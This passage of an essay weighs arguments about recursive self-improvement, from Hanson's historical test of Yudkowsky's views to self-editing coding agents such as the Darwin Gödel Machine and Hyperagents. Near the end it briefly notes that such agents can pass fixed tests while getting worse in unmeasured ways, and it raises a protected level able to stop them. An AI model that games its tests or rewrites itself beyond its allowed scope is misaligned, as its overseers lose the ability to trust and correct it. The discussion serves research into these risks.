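Even if the brain really does reorganize, that would not show that it rewrites the way it learns. If the auditory cortex can learn to process images, this may be because the same rules for changing connections work on many kinds of input. Those rules would then be like the fixed interpreter U, and the connections like the program it runs.

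On the other hand, learned connections also do some of the steering. An experienced chess player considers different moves from a beginner because of what she has learned, and the moves she considers affect what she learns next. So the brain constantly rewrites part of its meta level, while its overall layout stays much the same.

### Hanson's test against history

If changes to the meta level matter as much as Yudkowsky thinks, they should have left a mark on history. Robin Hanson made this argument on the blog Overcoming Bias, in *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism* (2008). He read Yudkowsky as a "meta-level determinist", someone who thinks that the speed of progress depends mainly on innovations in the following order of importance:

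- a new kind of optimization process, such as natural selection, human brains with culture, or an AI that can redesign itself
- improvements to such a process, such as cells, sex, writing and science
- object-level innovations that make further innovations possible

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had given no theoretical argument for this ranking, but thought it had testable implications. If the ranking were right, the beginning of human culture should have brought one of the largest increases in growth ever, writing and science smaller increases, and other innovations even smaller ones.

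Hanson first compared this with the fossil record. One list of its most dramatic events began with cells 3.8 billion years ago, followed by bacteria that formed filaments, complex cells, sexual reproduction (listed with a question mark) and animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five, cells and sex, improved natural selection. None was a new kind of optimization process, and Hanson added that the arrival of human culture was far less noticeable in the record.

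Readers disagreed with the last point. One answered that large North American mammals disappeared around when people arrived. Another remarked that nobody has found pottery or particle colliders from before human culture. These replies are reasonable, but fossils are a poor test because they show what bodies looked like, not how quickly designs were improving. Hanson himself expected only a weak match.

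His evidence from human history is better. He measured progress by population and the use of resources, and found three major increases in growth, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The increases were similar in size, but the ranking implies that the first should have been much larger. He also doubted that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote was little help to farmers. His argument could have been stronger, because farming is thousands of years older than writing. He thought that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect, and guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense enough economy.

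A later reader suggested that deeper changes take longer to affect everyday output. If so, writing might have been enormously important without causing a sudden jump. This could be true, but it makes the theory harder to test unless someone can predict the length of the delay. The two men were also measuring different things. Yudkowsky was interested in how improbable the resulting designs are, and a population can grow quickly without producing any new designs.

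Hanson granted that, other things being equal, changes closer to the meta level are probably more powerful. But he warned that a system able to change its own meta level may not know which changes would help. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) illustrates this, since most of the bacteria whose repair genes broke left no lasting descendants.

### Programs that edit their own code

Software offers a more direct test, because programmers can choose which parts of itself a program may rewrite. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps versions of itself based on test results, whereas Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine required proofs. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and change code. This agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

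The system then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent looks at the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent takes a test of its coding ability.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

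After 80 rounds, the best agent could view a file a few lines at a time and replace specific text, while the original could only view or replace whole files. It also made several attempts at a problem and used a language model to choose among them. It scored 50% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real Python projects, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results date from 2025, and newer language models have since replaced the ones used, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the scores themselves.

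Much of the gain seems to come from the new code. When Zhang and colleagues gave both versions a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon slowed. The system also improved less when it kept only its latest working version, because one bad edit then made later improvements harder. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

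The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its language model, its tests, its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, or the procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next edit. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. This makes sense when the improvement consists of code, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at editing its own program as a result.

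In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure editable too. They combined a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which makes the edits, into one program that the meta agent can rewrite, including its own part. A separate system for improving the procedure would itself have been fixed, and so would any further system added to improve that one. On Polyglot, the combinedCprogram did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also tested it on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing the reward signals that train a simulated robot. The table shows median scores from five runs on tasks the systems had not seen before.

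| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |

The starting agent's score of zero is misleading because the agent failed to give its answers in the required format, so some of the improvement came from learning the format rather than from judging papers better. The advantage over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant. The clearest result is that a fixed meta agent did significantly worse on both tasks.

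Other recent systems change different parts. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own tools while working on a problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive whole families of agents are. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as systems that can edit their own improvement procedure.

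*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that more freedom to rewrite also makes it harder to keep a program improving. The archive provides some protection, since earlier versions remain available after a bad edit. The fixed tests keep the standard of success from drifting, but an agent can do well on them while getting worse in ways they don't measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers warn that repeated self-modification could amplify such problems. They suggest exploring a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest, which would be a deliberately protected level.

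Hyperagents also introduces a measure of how good a program is at improving other programs. Zhang and colleagues froze a meta agent, let it make up to 50 new task agents for grading mathematical proofs, and recorded how much better the best one did than the agent it started from. The original meta agent could edit any of the task agent's code, but its median improvement was zero, much as Hanson's warning would suggest. Meta agents that had developed while working on papers and robots produced substantial improvements, although they had never worked on mathematics. They had developed methods that are useful for many tasks, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking performance. The language model, the tasks and the tests stayed fixed, and Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish that such improvement can accelerate itself or continue without limit.
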